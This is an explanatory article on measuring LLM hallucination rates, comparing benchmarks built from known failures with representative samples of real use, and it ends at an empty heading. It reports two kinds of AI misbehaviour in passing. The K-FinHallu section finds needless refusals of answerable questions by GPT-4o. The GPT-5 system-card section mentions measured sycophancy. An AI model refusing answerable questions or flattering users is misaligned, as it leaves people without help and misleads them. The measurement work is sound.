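# Hallucination rates on collected failures and in ordinary use: why they differ and how to report them

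## What does a hallucination rate measure?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes by predicting text a small piece at a time. Some of what it writes is wrong but reads as smoothly as the rest. Researchers call such output a hallucination, and a hallucination rate is the share of a model's outputs that contain one. Developers publish these rates when they release a model, and buyers and journalists repeat them, usually as a bare percentage. A bare percentage is hard to use because the same set of answers can yield 26%, 33% or 54%, depending only on what the tester divides by.

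### False statements and unsupported ones

*Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) reports that the field has not settled on one operational definition of hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the term for plausible but false statements. For example, when its researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, the chatbot gave three different titles, all of them wrong.

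That error is a false statement about the world, and anyone with a library catalogue could expose it. Other tests compare the output with a document. The tester asks the model to summarize a text, then checks whether the text supports the summary. Early work on hallucination mostly used tests of this kind, according to Norman and colleagues, and they are still used for professional tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a set of 120 legal tasks called Harvey LAB-AA and checks every finished document against the source files. A document that meets every other criterion but contains a material hallucination receives no credit.

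A summary can easily contain one kind of error without the other. Suppose an annual report gives a company's staff count as 4,100 when the true number is 4,900. A summary that repeats 4,100 is false but supported by the report. If the summary adds the company's correct founding year, which the model learned in training and the report omits, that claim is true but unsupported. A low hallucination rate on summaries is therefore weak evidence about how often a model invents facts when it has no document to use.

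A hallucination is output that states something false, or something its source does not support, as if it were established. "It may have been 1987, but I am not certain" is therefore not a hallucination, even if the year was 1988. Norman and colleagues also exclude text with qualifying language, but their definition is otherwise broader. It includes incoherent text and claims that cite no adequate source, so a correct answer without a citation can count against the model. Incoherence is better counted separately. Its crudest form is degeneration, in which the output collapses into repeated words or phrases, often until it reaches a length limit, and such output may state nothing false.

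### Claims, responses and conversations

Once hallucination is defined, the rate still depends on the inputs, the unit counted, the denominator, and the grader (the person or model that decides whether an output contains an error).

The same model can have different hallucination rates depending on whether a tester counts single claims, whole responses, or the turns of a conversation (a turn is one message from the user and the model's reply). Suppose that 1% of a model's claims are wrong, that the errors are independent of one another, and that each response makes seven claims. The probability that all seven claims are right is 0.99⁷, or about 0.932, so about 6.8% of responses contain an error. A conversation with ten such responses has 70 claims, and the probability that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 0.505, so about half of such conversations contain an error.

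Real errors need not be independent. A model that mistakes one person for another will probably get the employer and the birthplace wrong as well. The share of responses containing an error could be anywhere from 1%, if every bad response had all seven claims wrong, to 7%, if no response had more than one wrong claim. The claim-level rate can't narrow this range, so somebody has to look at whole responses to find the response-level rate.

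Response length also affects the two rates differently. If seven trivially true claims were added to every response, the claim-level rate would fall from 1% to 0.5%, but the response-level rate and the number of errors readers see would not change.

### What the tester divides by

A model that lacks an answer can guess or abstain (decline to give a specific answer). Tests that score only the percentage of right answers reward guessing. In OpenAI's example, a model asked for someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point if it names a random date, but no chance if it answers "I don't know."

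When a model can abstain, its hallucination rate has at least three defensible denominators. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 24% right and 75% wrong. OpenAI reports wrong answers as a share of all questions; the other two rows are calculated from the same results.

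| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions the model attempted | 54% | 76% |
| questions it did not get right | 33% | 99% |

The first row gives the chance that a question from this test gets a wrong answer. The second gives the chance that an answer is wrong once the model has given one, which helps a user decide whether to believe it. The third measures guessing, or how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer when it did not have the right one. In those cases, o4-mini almost never declined.

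Some of the most alarming hallucination rates in circulation use the third denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark that Artificial Analysis built on this denominator. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without documents or search, and are told to answer only if confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong. Each question asks for one short fact, so it makes no difference whether claims or responses are counted.

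A grading model then sorts the answers into four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. With *i* for the number of incorrect answers, *p* for partial ones (only in this formula) and *a* for abstentions,

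hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The formula does not include correct answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' page for the current version of the test, keeps the same definition.

In the launch results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a hallucination rate of 81%. This rate covers only the 61% of questions that the model did not get right, so its wrong answers made up 0.81 × 0.61, or about 49%, of all questions, not 81%. A model with a higher hallucination rate can therefore give fewer wrong answers. If another model took the same test and had a hallucination rate of 90% and an accuracy of 60%, its wrong answers would make up 0.90 × 0.40, or 36%, of all questions.

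The rate can even rise because a model has improved. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and declines 10. It answered 40 of the 50 questions it didn't get right, so its hallucination rate is 80%. Its successor correctly answers five of the questions the first model declined and is otherwise unchanged. Its rate is 40/45, or 89%, although it gives no more wrong answers. Something similar may explain a result from July, when Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5.5, a higher hallucination rate, and a slightly better overall index. The index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so wrong answers cannot have increased by as much as right ones.

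That subtraction also lets readers work out, from the newest scores, what share of all questions a model answered wrongly. On the v1.1 page, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score (the new name for the index) of 46. It therefore answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, which is about 69% of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Those two figures imply an accuracy of roughly 59% and wrong answers on only about 5% of all questions. Carbon answered fewer questions correctly on this test and gave no answer far more often. Whether that makes it the better model depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

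A very low rate should be interpreted with the same care. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. This means that it hardly ever guessed, which a model can do even if it knows almost nothing. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their index, on which such a program would have ranked fourth out of the 36 models at launch.

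### Who grades

Changing the grader can change a score even if the tested models stay the same. Jackson and colleagues chose a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human grading better than three other candidates did. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists two replacements since then, most recently OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly across the evaluations it updated that month, and attributed the rise to more robust grading.

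A grader has the most influence over the borderline classes. In the coal question, the answer "25" counts in the denominator either way, but it counts in the numerator only if the grader marks it as incorrect rather than partially correct. Source-based tests are even harder to judge, because the grader has to decide what a long document supports. Norman and colleagues want a human expert in the field to make that judgement. Graders of either kind make mistakes, and these affect the measured rate most when the true error rate is close to zero.

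### Which inputs

People who quote a hallucination rate most often leave out the inputs it was measured on. Artificial Analysis had an automated agent write its questions from authoritative sources, rather than drawing them from what users type. The agent aimed at facts that only an expert in the field would know. The company then tried each question on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. For version 1.1, it cut the set to 3,000 questions, removing, among others, those that models had largely mastered. Most models scored lower afterwards, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the change in questions and not to the models getting worse.

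Reports of a hallucination rate can omit that it was measured on difficult questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement, opens by saying that all but three models are more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, and adds "when given a difficult question" only several paragraphs later. A page on Voronoi, a site for data graphics, left out the qualification and presented a December 2025 snapshot of the company's accuracy and hallucination figures as what users encounter in real deployments. Jackson and colleagues had warned that even their broad grouping of models by reliability might not hold for questions of different difficulty.

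Suppose a town library puts a chatbot on its website, and visitors ask it about opening hours, renewals and late fees. When the staff notice a wrong answer, they copy the question into a folder. The folder becomes a failure set, which is a collection of test cases that someone chose because one or more models failed on them or because they expected a failure. Other failure sets come from deliberate attempts to make a model fail. The library's chatbot is the mining model, the one whose failures determined what went into the folder.

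A colleague instead takes the log of all 40,000 questions that visitors asked last month and has a computer pick 500 at random. This is a representative sample, because it comes from a defined body of real use and each question had a known chance of selection, here 1 in 80. If the chatbot answers 10 of the 500 wrongly, she estimates a workload rate of 2%. The workload rate is the share of outputs that are wrong across the real use the system receives. The folder and the sample may well have questions in common, but they differ in how those questions were collected.

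Both collections simplify by treating each question as one the chatbot either gets right or gets wrong. Language models usually choose each next piece of text partly by chance, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer another. Each generation from an input is called a run. If the librarian asks "Are you open on Easter Monday?" 100 times and 30 of the runs give the wrong answer, she can estimate the chance of failure on that question at about 0.3. This chance is the per-input failure probability, written *p*. It depends on both the question and the model, so the same chatbot may explain how to renew a loan thousands of times without an error. The workload rate is the average of *p* over all the questions visitors ask, weighted by how often each is asked.

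Artificial Analysis runs each AA-Omniscience question once. Jackson and colleagues justify this by reporting that the overall index barely changed across ten repetitions with a sample of models. That is reasonable for an overall score, but individual answers can still vary between runs, because among thousands of questions, those that change from right to wrong can offset those that change from wrong to right. To estimate *p* for any one question, a tester has to run it many times.

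## How are sets of known failures built?

The library's folder grew one complaint at a time. Researchers and AI companies also collect failures on purpose, for example by writing questions until a model gets one wrong or by inserting errors into correct answers. The method determines which models' weaknesses the set contains, and it can raise or lower the error rate later measured on a new model.

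### Questions written to make a model fail

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested how often language models repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They call such answers imitative falsehoods, because a model that learns to predict human text also learns popular mistakes. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, put them several times to GPT-3-175B, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and removed those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more, which they did not test on GPT-3 first.

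The best performer, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the 817 questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both truthful and informative.

Only some of TruthfulQA's questions went through the filter, so the dataset shows how much the selection lowered the score of the model used to filter them. Lin and colleagues report average truth scores, from 0 to 1, for the whole set and for the unfiltered questions, and the scores on the filtered questions can be calculated from these. GPT-J, a smaller model of similar design, was not used in the selection.

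| Average truth score | GPT-3-175B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| 380 unfiltered questions | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 437 questions filtered with GPT-3 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The two models were about equally truthful on the unfiltered questions, but GPT-3 looks much worse on the filtered ones. GPT-J's score also fell, by 0.05, so the filtered questions were probably somewhat harder for any model of this kind. GPT-3's score fell by 0.14, and the extra 0.09 is a rough estimate of what it lost by being the mining model. Anyone who ranks models on a failure set should check whether one of them was used to build it.

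Lin and colleagues also turned TruthfulQA questions into ordinary trivia or common-sense questions by changing one to three words. The largest GPT-3 and GPT-J models did well on these, although they had done badly on the originals. Lin and colleagues warn that their questions did not come from a deployed system, so TruthfulQA scores may overestimate or underestimate truthfulness in real use.

OpenAI's SimpleQA, described by Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asks about obscure facts rather than popular myths. Human trainers wrote each question and could keep it only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. For most of the work, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, one came from the older GPT-3.5, which made the questions slightly easier.

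Requiring at least one of four answers to be wrong is a loose filter. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a question passes with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The trainers' choice of topics probably did more to make SimpleQA hard. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that 119 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded, and they suspect that the trainers' incentives led to such repetition.

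To check that the questions were not hard only for OpenAI's models, Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%, so the questions were hard for Claude too. The check can't show how much the selection lowered the scores of OpenAI's models, because SimpleQA has no unfiltered questions to compare with.

Haas and colleagues at Google cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. When several questions shared a source or resembled each other, they preferred to keep one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. They also removed ambiguous questions and corrected reference answers, which made the test easier. To make it harder again, they dropped 73 questions that all the leading models could solve. This last step lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted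 ones, from 58.4 to 55.6. Across 13 models, the average score was almost exactly the same as on the original SimpleQA. The researchers thus partly chose the overall level of the scores.

GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower than on SimpleQA, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. GPT-4o was a mining model, and the two Claude models are closely related to another. Selection would produce this pattern, but the pattern isn't proof of it, because the mix of topics also changed and no Gemini model's score fell by a statistically significant amount.

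In the September 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, answering 55.3% of the questions correctly and about 44% incorrectly. Claude Opus 4 came seventh with 19.2% correct, but it answered only about 16% incorrectly because it declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions. These figures are a year old, and the companies have since released newer models. They also apply only to models working from memory. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect results when models can use tools such as web search, so the scores are of little use to someone using a chatbot with search.

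A stricter filter requires several models to fail on the same question. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) tested 17 models on 1,153 Arabic questions and kept the 327 on which at least three hallucinated. If each model independently had a 5% chance of failing on a question, that question would pass this filter about 5% of the time and SimpleQA's filter about 19% of the time. Requiring three failures therefore excludes many questions that a model missed by chance.

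The filter also sets a minimum error rate. Each of the 327 questions had at least three failures among 17 answers, so the average hallucination rate on those answers must be at least 3/17, or about 18%, however good the models are. Alansari and Luqman then evaluated the same 17 models on the finished set, which also includes 500 new questions that they modelled on the failures but did not test in advance. The average over those 17 models therefore partly reflects the selection. A model not used in the selection would give a fairer measure of how hard the questions are.

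### Cases picked by probe models

A team can also run models on existing questions and keep the difficult ones. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, built DeepHalluBench this way to test deep research agents, which plan a search, read web pages and write a report. They gathered 322 candidate queries from three earlier tests and ran two open-source agents, gpt-researcher and MiroThinker, on all of them. They averaged each query's hallucination score over the two agents and kept the 25 highest-scoring queries from each earlier test. They then added 25 unanswerable queries, made by changing details in solvable ones until no answer met all the conditions.

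The score that decided which queries got in covers more than hallucination in the ordinary sense. It is the average of four parts:

- claims that the sources do not support, or that cite the wrong source
- relevant evidence that the agent found but did not use
- parts of the request that the agent misread or neglected
- later steps that build on earlier errors.

Unused evidence had the highest value of the four in five of the six agents that Zhan and colleagues later tested. Some queries may therefore have entered the set mainly because the probes overlooked good sources, not because they made anything up.

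Zhan and colleagues say that using two probes finds queries that expose shared weaknesses, rather than queries that are hard for only one agent. Ranking queries by the average of the two scores does not guarantee this. A query on which the probes score 0.8 and 0.1 averages 0.45, so it ranks above one on which both score 0.4. Ranking by the lower score would fit the claim better, because a query would rank high only if both probes did badly on it.

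The best evidence that the weaknesses are shared is that all six of the other agents made errors on the chosen queries. Between 22% and 32% of their claims were unsupported or cited the wrong source. But those agents might have done just as badly on the 247 candidate queries that the probes did not select. Running the agents on a random sample of those candidates would settle the question. If the weaknesses are shared, the agents should do clearly worse on the chosen queries.

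The agents also failed in quite different ways. Gemini's agent treated every unanswerable query as answerable. Salesforce's agent correctly rejected 80% of the unanswerable queries, but it got no answerable queries right in the part of the test with short, checkable answers. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that other probes might have picked a somewhat different set. Using two probes protects better than using one against the oddities of a single agent, but the claim of shared weaknesses is still untested.

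### Real questions and user reports

Some failure sets start from real user queries. HaluEval-Wild, for instance, filters such queries for difficulty. Their advantage over invented questions is that they contain the vague wording and missing context that a professional question writer tends to fix. However, the filter removes the easy questions, which may be most of what people ask, so the set no longer shows how common the hard ones are. If a weak model does the filtering, much of the set may be easy for a stronger one.

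Companies can also collect conversations that users flagged as wrong, and OpenAI has tested GPT-5.5 on such conversations. These collections contain only errors that somebody noticed and reported. If a library's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, a visitor will notice when the door is locked, but someone who is told the wrong founding year will probably never find out.

This can badly distort the mix of errors. Suppose the chatbot gives 800 wrong answers in a month, 500 about opening hours and 300 about local history. Visitors report one in five of the errors about opening hours, but only one in a hundred of those about local history. The staff therefore receive 100 reports about opening hours and three about local history. Local history makes up 38% of the errors but only 3% of the reports. Staff who used the reports to decide what to fix would hardly look at local history.

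Users can also flag correct answers that they dislike or misunderstand. The mining model is whichever model was running when the users complained. A new model might do well on those conversations and still make different errors that users haven't had time to report.

### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers who want full control over the errors can plant them. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *K-FinHallu* to test detectors, models that check another model's answers. They began with 202 simulated conversations about Korean financial documents. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash altered a few words in some of the answers, such as a number or a financial term, so that the documents no longer supported those answers. In other cases the researchers removed the passage that supported a good answer, or replaced a good answer with a refusal. The finished test has 404 faithful cases and 404 with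 a planted error.

Half the cases contain an error because Cho and colleagues designed the test that way, so it can't show how often models make errors. The detectors' scores also depend on this choice. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the off-the-shelf detector that best distinguished faithful cases from altered ones, caught 84% of the planted errors. Its published precision implies that it also wrongly flagged about 11% of the faithful cases. If only 3.5% of a service's answers were wrong, only about one in five flags from a detector with the same two rates would be correct.

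How easily planted failures are detected also depends on the model that plants them. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized 93% of the irrelevant answers planted by GPT-4o but only 68% of those planted by Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o tended to go off topic, which is easy to spot. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked a nearby fact from the same document that looked relevant but did not answer the question.

Cho and colleagues also measured how often errors occur when none are planted. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash write their own answers for the 404 faithful cases. A third model, GPT-5-mini, judged the answers and found content errors in 14 of GPT-4o's (3.5%) and 21 of Gemini's (5.2%). An answer had a content error if it contradicted the documents, added something unsupported or missed the question.

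These low figures leave out two other failures that Cho and colleagues count as hallucinations: refusing to answer a question that the documents answer, and answering one that they do not. Including them raises the totals to 214 for GPT-4o (53%) and 68 for Gemini (17%). Most of GPT-4o's failures are needless refusals, which are unhelpful but contain no false claims. Excluding only these refusals reverses the ranking, with rates of 6.9% for GPT-4o and 16.1% for Gemini.

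These figures come from simulated conversations, so none of them is a workload rate. To estimate a rate in real use, Cho and colleagues used a field test of a Korean financial service. Human assessors read 2,265 of its responses and flagged 960 as faulty. Experts examined 434 of the flagged responses and confirmed hallucinations in 224, or 51.6%. Applying that share to all 960 gives the published estimate that 21.9% of all responses contained hallucinations. The estimate assumes that the 434 were typical of the 960 and that the unflagged responses contained no hallucinations.

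The field test also shows how planted errors differ from natural ones. Cho and colleagues made answers contradict their sources in four ways, including changing a qualifying word. Such changes accounted for one of the 224 confirmed hallucinations, while invented details accounted for 73. Testing a detector on planted errors shows which kinds it can catch, but developers still need field data to learn which kinds are common.

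### What failure sets do well

A failure set reduces the work of finding errors to study. In the free-response test with GPT-4o, a grader had to read about 29 answers for every content error, so collecting 100 such errors would take about 2,900 answers. On a failure set where the model is wrong half the time, it would take 200. The saving is larger when each output is long. To check their grading method, Zhan and colleagues had two annotators go through 20 research runs, which contained about 8,800 claims and actions. One pass took 25 to 50 hours of work.

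Failure sets are also suited to regression testing, a software engineering practice in which developers rerun old tests after every change to see whether a fixed fault has come back. The library's staff could rerun their folder each time they update the chatbot. They should add some questions the chatbot has always answered correctly, since an update can break those too, and rerunning only old failures would not reveal it.

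Hard questions also help distinguish strong models. Haas and colleagues describe TruthfulQA and two other older tests as saturated, meaning that modern models do so well on them that the scores no longer separate the best ones. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 easy questions and make five and ten errors. Chance could easily explain that difference, but it almost certainly couldn't explain a difference between 300 and 450 errors on 1,000 hard questions. The result on hard questions shows which model is better on those questions, but it is weaker evidence about easy ones, particularly if one of the two models was used to help select the hard set.

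### How a failure set ages

A failure set gets less informative as models learn its cases. Once the questions and answers are public, they can end up in the training data for later models. Developers may also train on known failures deliberately, which is a reasonable way to fix them. Either way, a better score may only mean that the model has learned those particular answers.

Suppose the questions in the library's folder account for 120 of the chatbot's 800 wrong answers a month. If the staff give the chatbot the correct answer to each question, its error rate on the folder drops to zero, but its workload rate drops only from 2% to 1.7%, because it still gives the other 680 wrong answers. The staff can check whether the fix also helped with similar questions by writing new ones of the same kinds and comparing the results. If the chatbot does much better on the old questions than on the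 new ones, it has mostly memorized the answers.

A set of known failures can become outdated even if no model trains on it, because it reflects the weaknesses of the model used to find those failures, and later models may have different ones. TruthfulQA contains questions that GPT-3 got wrong in 2021, so a perfect score today would not show what newer models get wrong.

Mistakes in the answer key also matter more as models improve. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty, for example because they were ambiguous or had more than one correct answer. These faults made little difference when GPT-4o was getting 61% wrong. But if a model erred on only 1% of the sound questions and the grader marked it wrong on every faulty one, its measured error rate would be about 4%, and three quarters of its apparent errors would be faults in the test.

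The usual remedy is to replace old questions or remove those that models now reliably answer correctly, as Artificial Analysis did with AA-Omniscience. Scores from before and after such a change should not share a trend line unless the tester also runs some older models on the new version.

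## How is the error rate in ordinary use measured?

To measure the error rate in ordinary use, a tester has to decide beforehand whose use to count, over what period, and how to pick cases. A failure set can begin without these decisions, using whatever errors come in.

### What makes a sample representative

A sample can only represent a particular population, so the tester has to name one. For the library's chatbot, that population might be every question visitors typed on the website in September. She draws the sample from a list called the sampling frame, which here is the log of those questions. If the log leaves out questions sent through the library's phone app, the sample can't show how well the chatbot answers them.

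Every question in the frame needs a known chance of selection, but the chances need not be equal. Suppose 4,000 of the month's 40,000 questions are about local history, and the tester wants a closer look at them. She draws 250 of these (1 in 16) and 250 of the other 36,000 (1 in 144), and finds 20 wrong answers in the first group and 3 in the second. The raw error rate, 23/500 or 4.6%, is too high because she deliberately took too many local-history questions. To correct it, she multiplies each error by the number of questions that its case represents:

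estimated errors = 20 × 16 + 3 × 144 = 752.

Dividing by 40,000 gives about 1.9%. She can't correct the folder of complaints this way, because nobody knows the chance that a given wrong answer would end up in it.

The time window matters because questions change during the year. A sample from September will contain more questions from new students than one from July. The chatbot must also run as it does for visitors, with the same instructions, documents and search tool. If the tester switches off a search tool that visitors can use, she is measuring a different product from the one they use.

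Company reports don't always use "representative" to mean typical. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.2, describes the conversations in its Production Benchmarks, which test for harmful content, as "representative of challenging examples from production data". OpenAI built these benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, so they are a failure set by the definitions used here. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not reflect average traffic.

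### Turns, conversations and users

Even with a complete log, the measured error rate depends on whether the tester picks people, conversations or questions at random. Suppose 100 people use the library's chatbot in a week. Ninety of them have one conversation each and ask two questions, and the chatbot gets 1% of their questions wrong. The other ten are tracing their family trees. Each has three conversations of 14 questions, and the chatbot gets 10% of those wrong. Together, these ten people ask 420 of the week's 600 questions.

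| What the tester picks at random | Expected error rate |
|---|---|
| a question | 7.3% |
| a conversation, then one question from it | 3.3% |
| a person, then one of that person's questions | 1.9% |

The first figure is the workload rate, because it gives every output the same weight. The last figure is the average of 100 personal error rates, which is more useful to a librarian who wants to know how well the chatbot serves the average visitor. A tester who sampled conversations can still estimate the workload rate by weighting each conversation's error rate by its number of questions, but only if she recorded those numbers along with the percentages.

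OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 describes its sampling frame unusually clearly, although OpenAI used the sample to forecast disallowed content rather than factual errors. OpenAI sampled uniformly from ChatGPT conversations whose users let the company use their data to improve its models, excluding conversations with images or other media. It then had the unreleased model rewrite the final answer in each conversation. OpenAI reports the results per turn, for example about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 turns. But this method gives a conversation of two turns the same weight as one of fifty, and it never tests the earlier answers. The per-turn figure is accurate only if final answers break the rules about as often as other answers do. That is uncertain, since some people stop when they have what they wanted and others when they give up.

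### Factual errors in ChatGPT traffic

In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included a measurement of factual errors on prompts that the company describes as representative of real ChatGPT conversations. It compared gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, with its predecessor o3, and the faster gpt-5-main with its predecessor GPT-4o. All four models could browse the web. OpenAI published these results:

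| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The first column counts minor and major errors, but the second counts only major ones, so the roughly 95% of gpt-5-thinking's responses without a major error may include some with minor errors. With 7.2 correct claims per response and 4.5% of claims wrong, an average response made about 7.5 claims (7.2/0.955), of which about 0.34 were wrong. The share of responses with an error of any kind could be from 4.8% to about 34%, depending on how the wrong claims were spread across responses.

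The older models also rank differently in the two columns. A slightly smaller share of o3's claims than of GPT-4o's were wrong, but more of o3's responses had a major error. One likely reason is that o3 made more claims per response, about 8.8 compared with GPT-4o's 7.8.

A language model with web access graded each response by extracting factual claims and looking for errors in them. To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims it had extracted, and they agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, which gave the company confidence in the grader.

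A 25% disagreement rate is large next to an error rate of 4.5%. If every verdict was either "right" or "wrong", only one side marked the claim wrong in each disagreement. If the grader also marked at least as many claims wrong as the people did, as OpenAI's inspection suggests, it made at least half of those "wrong" verdicts, and so marked at least 12.5% of the validation claims wrong. That is far more than it found for gpt-5-thinking, so the validation claims were probably not typical of that model's output, and we can't learn much from the agreement figure about how far off the 4.5% might be. The comparison between models is safer because the same grader judged all four, although it might still miss some models' errors more often than others'.

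OpenAI does not report there how many prompts it used, when users wrote them, or how it chose them. Elsewhere in the card, it says it measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, on a random sample of gpt-5-main's responses in live traffic. Sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users compared with GPT-4o. The hallucination figures are not reported separately for free and paid users, and they exclude the many requests that other companies' software sends to the models without browsing enabled.

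Still, measuring errors on ChatGPT prompts can show when public benchmarks overstate the improvement for users. OpenAI also tested the models on LongFact and FActScore, two public tests that ask for detailed answers about people, places and other topics. On those tests, gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3. On the ChatGPT prompts, its share of incorrect claims was only 2.8 times lower.

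### Later models

OpenAI repeated the measurement for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, again counting wrong claims and responses with a major error, and concluded that GPT-5.2 Thinking was on par with its predecessors or slightly better. It also used a classifier, a model that sorts prompts by topic, to pick out prompts in five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With browsing on, the hallucination rate was below 1% among the prompts the classifier assigned to each area. None of the areas covers health, which OpenAI had named in the GPT-5 card as one of ChatGPT's most common uses.

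OpenAI published the overall rates as charts. The figures below are second-hand, from the news site Aigazine, so they warrant some caution.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

In August, GPT-5 Thinking's figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. If Aigazine's numbers are right, its claim-level rate fell by three quarters in four months while its response-level rate rose by half. A real change in accuracy is unlikely to have moved the two rates in opposite directions, so OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counted claims. It also tests the latest version of each older model, which may differ from the one it launched. Whatever the cause, a chart running from August's 4.5% to December's 0.8% would greatly exaggerate the progress.

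OpenAI's launch announcement also said that responses with errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 Thinking than with GPT-5.1 Thinking on a set of ChatGPT queries. OpenAI had turned on search and set reasoning effort to the maximum, so users who choose a lower setting may see a different rate. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post, cites Mashable for a hallucination rate of 10.9%, apparently without browsing. A reader could find 0.8%, 5.8% and 10.9% for the same model within days of its release.

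OpenAI's more recent factuality results come from failure sets. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's on prompts where users had flagged errors. The hallucination sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 card and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cover only flagged conversations. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that it expects much higher error rates in these conversations than in production. These results therefore don't measure how often the newer models make factual errors in ordinary use.

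### What public chat logs can show

Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can use published logs such as LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which each contain about a million real conversations between people and chatbots. The questions in these logs weren't written for a test, and because the logs are public, other researchers can check any result based on them.

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, built a test called AuthenHallu from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log covering April to August 2023. They kept English dialogues with exactly two questions and two answers, then removed duplicates and any dialogues that were unsafe, contained redacted names, or had very short or very long questions. That left about 48,000. They then grouped the questions by topic and dropped the groups that were mostly about code or stories,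 because such output is hard to judge objectively. About 25,600 dialogues remained, or 2.6% of the log.

AuthenHallu contains 400 dialogues from these clusters, with each cluster contributing in proportion to its size. The dialogues were not drawn at random within a cluster but were the ones closest to its centre, which are the most typical. A dialogue with an unusual question therefore had no chance of selection. This makes AuthenHallu a collection of real use but not a representative sample as defined here, even of the 25,600 dialogues.

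Three people labelled the first 200 dialogues, and one of them labelled the rest. Their agreement on whether an answer contained a hallucination was moderate, at 0.591 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers, or 31.4%. The rate was 60% for questions about maths and numbers and zero for jokes, so the same models would have had a higher overall rate if more of the questions had been about maths and numbers.

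The 251 errors fell in only 163 of the dialogues, which means that both answers were wrong in 88. If errors had been independent, that would have happened in about 39. The clustering is no surprise, since the two answers in a dialogue come from the same model and often concern the same subject. But it makes 800 answers less informative than they seem. For *n* answers in dialogues of *m* answers each, the equivalent number of independent answers is

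*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between errors in the same dialogue. Here *m* is 2 and ρ is about 0.56, so the 800 answers are worth about 510 independent ones. Testers who sample long conversations and grade every turn can lose much more than this.

### Why the two results differ

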